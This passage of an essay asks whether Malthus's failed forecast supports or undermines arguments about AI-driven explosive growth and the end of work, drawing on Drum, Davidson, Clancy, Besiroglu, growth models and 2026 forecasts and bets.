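The change was hard to see even decades later. In 1848, with railways and telegraphs already spreading, John Stuart Mill wrote in his *Principles of Political Economy* that it was questionable whether all the inventions so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". DeLong points out that Mill revised many parts of the book but kept that sentence in the 1871 edition. If Mill could not see the change by then, we can hardly blame Malthus for missing it in 1798.

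But Mill made a more careful claim, that inventions had "not yet begun" to make the great changes they were capable of, and would do so once institutions were just and people limited their numbers with foresight. Malthus could have written something similar in 1798 without any new evidence, because he already knew Condorcet's proposal for limiting births, which was one of the two things that would prove him wrong. He could not have known that wages were about to rise.

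Krugman argues that the technological takeoff came from a new scientific culture, curious and interested in evidence, which was also "the kind of culture that could produce people like Malthus". If so, the first careful account of the old economy was likely to appear around the time that economy was ending.

This is probably partly right, since Malthus relied on American population figures and on the habit of arguing from them. But it explains the timing only loosely. That culture was already growing in the seventeenth century, so it could have produced a similar argument a hundred years earlier. The argument could also arise without an industrial revolution nearby. Hong Liangji, a Chinese official, published a similar warning about population in 1793, and living standards in China did not take off until the late twentieth century.

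## Who uses the case in arguments about AI, and does it support them?

Writers on AI use Malthus in opposite ways. Some compare him to people who doubt that AI will change much, because he trusted an old pattern that was about to end. Others compare people who warn about AI to later population alarmists, who predicted disasters that never arrived. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom apply Malthus's model directly to AI, which makes sense whether or not his forecast came true.

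### The man who trusted the past

Kevin Drum made the fullest comparison in 2013, in Mother Jones' *Yes, the Luddites Were Wrong. But So Was Thomas Malthus*. He was answering the common argument that computers won't put everyone out of work because machines didn't in the nineteenth century. Drum replied that people in 1798 could have argued from the record in the same way. The mouldboard plough, the printing press and the lateen sail had not made life better, so they could have expected no more from new machines. He also lists the cotton gin, which is an odd example because it was only a few years old in 1798 and belonged to the new economy. Yet mechanical power did make life better, so Drum calls the record of past technologies "the beginning of the argument, not a slam dunk riposte".

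Drum overstates how well Malthus described earlier centuries, but he is right that a long run of technologies that did not replace workers doesn't prove that the next one won't. His claim that the next one will replace them depends on a separate premise, stated in a postscript, that machines will fairly soon be about as intelligent as humans. The Malthus example answers one objection to Drum's conclusion but is not evidence for that premise.

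Later writers give Malthus a smaller role. *The Economist* used him to introduce AI-driven growth in its briefing of 24 July 2025. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* mentions him only to describe the scarcity that industry ended.

The best-known arguments of this kind don't mention Malthus. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) compares two trends. Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that it will keep growing at about that rate. But the growth rate of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took thousands of years and the second a few hundred, so a naive extrapolation puts the third, to 30%, within decades. Davidson did not trust either trend by itself, and concluded that 120 years of steady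 growth is too little evidence to rule out another acceleration.

Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, argued much the same against the economist Matt Clancy in their 2023 piece *The Great Inflection?*. He pointed out that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and he thought this history was reason enough to judge the arguments for 20% growth on their merits. Clancy accepted this modest claim, but they disagreed about how likely very fast growth was. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance, and Clancy 10% to 20%, that growth would be at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more if AI came to do the vast majority of human tasks.

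### The false alarms

People who dismiss warnings about AI usually cite Malthus's successors. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). World population then doubled, but agricultural efficiency tripled. The essay also blames ideas like Ehrlich's for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, which suggests that a false alarm can do great harm.

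Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when a catastrophe will happen, but it has little bearing on whether Yudkowsky is right. Ehrlich was wrong because farmers raised yields faster than he expected, which isn't evidence about whether people could control a machine more capable than they are. We also can't judge warnings of extinction by their track record, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The essay makes a better argument that doesn't depend on Ehrlich, which is that computers mastered chess by playing millions of games against themselves and cannot practise on the real world in that way.

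Partridge (2026) uses Ehrlich to argue against a different fear, that AI will end work. He lists Ehrlich with the Club of Rome, which warned in 1972 that several metals would run out, and Jeremy Rifkin, who published *The End of Work* in 1995. American employment then rose from 124 million to 158 million by early 2020. Partridge's best example is the cash machine, which took over the routine work of bank tellers. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and by 2010 employed more tellers than in 1980.

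Partridge admits one exception, working horses. Britain had more than a million at the peak and almost none within a generation, because horses could not retrain. In admitting this, Partridge concedes most of what Drum needs for his argument. Tellers kept their jobs because they could do things the machines could not, and Drum is asking what happens when no such things are left. Partridge expects people to move into care, craft and other work that requires a body or a human presence. He may be right, but that depends on the limits of AI and on what customers will want, and the history of bank tellers cannot establish either.

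*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) likens computer-aided forecasts of AI doom to Ehrlich's book and to *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's report. But Recht calls the AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", because companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build what the scenarios describe. This weakens the comparison, since nobody was spending such sums to cause a famine.

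### Workers that can be copied

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describe economies with digital workers, such as software copies of human minds. Suppose anyone can make another worker for the price of the computer that runs it. As long as a worker earns more than that computer costs, making more copies is profitable, and competition among the workers pushes the wage down until it just covers that cost.

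This is Malthus's argument with copying in place of births, except that software would have no demographic transition. Its numbers could double in days, so hardly any rate of invention could keep wages from falling. Total output might grow explosively while the wage fell below what a person needs to buy food, and people would have to live on property or public support. Whether this happens depends on how much copying costs and who controls it, and what happened to English labourers after 1798 isn't evidence either way.

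### How much can one break show?

We remember Malthus because the pattern he trusted broke. People who trusted a trend and were right rarely become famous for it, so memorable failures are a biased sample. Devereaux's *Fireside Friday* points out that Malthus could not see past his own year, while we can also see what came after farming societies. It argues that this makes us lucky rather than clever. Like Malthus, both sceptics and enthusiasts about AI have to judge a trend without knowing what comes next.

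To estimate a probability from history, we would have to count the breaks and the occasions when one could have happened. Besiroglu's two accelerations in about ten thousand years imply roughly a 2% chance per century. Taken literally, Davidson's shrinking intervals between accelerations imply that another is almost certain within decades. Both estimates come from the same history, and it is too short for us to determine which to use.

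Some expected accelerations in economic growth also failed to arrive. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, suggests that at the end of the 1960s it would not have seemed absurd to expect growth in the leading economies to double. World population growth was near its peak, which meant more potential inventors. More people were going to university, and engineers were using computers to design better computers. But American growth slumped after 1970.

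The physicist Heinz von Foerster is a closer parallel because his equations matched past population data, with startling accuracy according to Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *1960*. They put the end of the world at 13 November 2026. In such equations, the growth rate rises with the population. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so an infinite number of doublings fits into 2,000 years. The exact date, a Friday the 13th, was a joke. But population growth stopped accelerating soon after his forecast. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Davidson reports that a similar curve fitted to world output reaches infinity in 2047.

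Bad data may also explain much of the curve's smoothness. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that population and output figures for early centuries are largely guesses. In his view, the evidence fits a few separate jumps at least as well as one long acceleration. If he is right, there is no historical trend from which to predict when the next jump will come.

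Even the size of the Industrial Revolution is open to dispute as a precedent. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) starts from the usual figures, which show British income per head growing by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and by 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, a fifteenfold acceleration. But years with growth of at least 0.7%, ten times the earlier average, were fairly common at the outset of the Industrial Revolution, while ten times today's average is far outside modern experience. Clancy calculates that an equally large acceleration today, measured against the normal variation in yearly growth, would take the leading economies to about 2.8% a year.

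The aftermath of the Black Death supports Clancy. Broadberry's figures for England imply growth of about 0.8% a year for half a century, which is close to the later rate, if only because so many people had died. I would not treat 2.8% as a forecast, because it depends on how unstable the old economy was from year to year, which has nothing to do with what AI can do. But Clancy has a good answer to anyone who says tenfold accelerations have happened before and so could easily happen again.

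Forecasts of AI progress extrapolate too. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) raises the possibility that the easiest innovations are already behind us, in which case AI-driven progress could slow. Someone who uses Malthus to mock faith in steady growth cannot consistently assume that rapid AI progress must continue.

### A cause instead of a curve

The best reply to all this is that we now have a theory of why growth sped up, and can use it to predict when a trend should fail. Davidson describes a loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This is Malthus's link between food and births, with the added step that some of the extra people invent things. The fall in births after about 1880 broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies settled at a constant rate. If AI can replace human labour in research as well as production, more output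 would pay for more AI systems, and the loop would start again.

The arithmetic shows what this requires. Davidson gives the standard equation for capital,

dK/dt = sY − δK

where K is the stock of capital, Y is output, s is the share of output reinvested and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. In an ordinary economy, extra machines eventually stand idle for lack of workers. If machines could do all the work, output would simply be proportional to capital, Y = aK, and the economy would grow at a rate of

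sa − δ.

If the saving rate s is 25%, the depreciation rate δ is 5% (both illustrative values), and a year's output is worth a third of the capital stock, growth is about 3%. To reach 30%, capital would have to produce 1.4 times its own value every year, or its full value in about nine months. Full automation removes the shortage of workers, but explosive growth also needs machines that are far more productive for their cost. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add that rapid automation could by itself produce a large one-off jump in output.

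Clancy's main objection in the 2023 debate is that the tasks machines cannot yet do limit how much progress can speed up. He uses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which invention requires many different tasks and none can be skipped. If machines take over half of them, the people who did those tasks can move to the other half, and progress becomes twice as fast at most. By the same reasoning, a tenfold speed-up would require machines to do 90% of the tasks. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year while every task gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this describes the twentieth century, when machines took over work on docks, on assembly lines and in calculation, and growth never sped up.

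Besiroglu replied that human bottlenecks are weaker than this, because very large amounts of automated work can partly make up for them. He estimated that with 75% of tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers would have about the same effect as doubling all human labour. Potlogea and Ho go further in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). In their model, growth can pass 20% a year once AI does about 30% of tasks. Besiroglu also said that in the twentieth century each machine took over a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere, whereas an AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once.

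Although the two men assign different probabilities to explosive growth, both think it most likely needs automation to accelerate or become complete. A century of steady automation is strong evidence against expecting a boom from partial automation at the usual pace. It is much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines do everything, because there has never been one.

Neither side has persuaded the other since. Clancy returned to the disagreement in *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026), where he describes a 2022 tournament that rewarded participants for understanding their opponents. Participants estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median AI expert said 25% both before and after the discussion. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, went from 5%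 to 2.5%. Clancy thinks the arguments are too weak to move people far from their initial beliefs. The same is true of Malthus's case, which should make someone who starts at 0% reconsider but gives someone at 5% little reason to move to 25%.

### What has happened by late 2026?

If the causal account is right, AI will first speed up AI research. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, discussed this in a 2026 interview with James Pethokoukis (*FP! Week In Review #41*, Faster, Please! newsletter). He said AI was already "super helpful" for writing code, and that the AI company Anthropic projected its models would be coding their own successors by the end of 2028. He allowed that this might be a couple of years too optimistic.

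He expects the rest of the economy to move more slowly, because companies will need time to work out how to reorganise around AI. As a warning, he cites old forecasts that driverless taxis would soon be everywhere. If he is right, AI research could accelerate well before economic output does.

Economic growth has not yet changed. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, put the current rate at about 2% a year. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey of economists, AI staff and forecasters, the median forecast was 2.5%, rising to around 4% if AI surpasses humans at many cognitive and physical tasks. Ordinary growth today doesn't refute the causal account, which expects a boom only after machines have taken over most work, but it does make very early dates for that boom less likely.

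Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy, attacks one such date in the same issue of Faster, Please! He criticizes AI 2040, a scenario in which output grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. He accepts that superintelligence could come soon but finds these numbers absurd, partly because the public would resist, and notes that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs. He suggests that one absurd premise may discredit the whole scenario.

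Pethokoukis points to a cause, political resistance, that could hold growth down however capable AI becomes. Drum's comparison to Malthus doesn't address that cause, though it would be a fair reply if Pethokoukis meant only that such growth has never happened. But a rule about self-checkouts is weak evidence that resistance would succeed everywhere, especially if countries compete. As Pethokoukis's own position implies, a scenario can also be right about the technology even if it is wrong about growth.

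Moll and Imas make the sceptical case more carefully. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, and they accept that textbook growth theory allows the economy to double every year. But that would require several things at once, including automation across the whole economy, customers for the extra output, and firms willing to invest in producing it. They also recommend translating growth rates into income levels. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in fifteen years, which would already be extraordinary, while 16.6% multiplies it by ten. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and 4% to 5% a more reasonable guess.

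Under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill. The three win if American income per head grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, they break even if their chance of winning is 20%, or somewhat higher if money would be worth less to them in an economy growing that fast. Davidson's question was about any time before 2100, so it would remain open if the three lost the bet.
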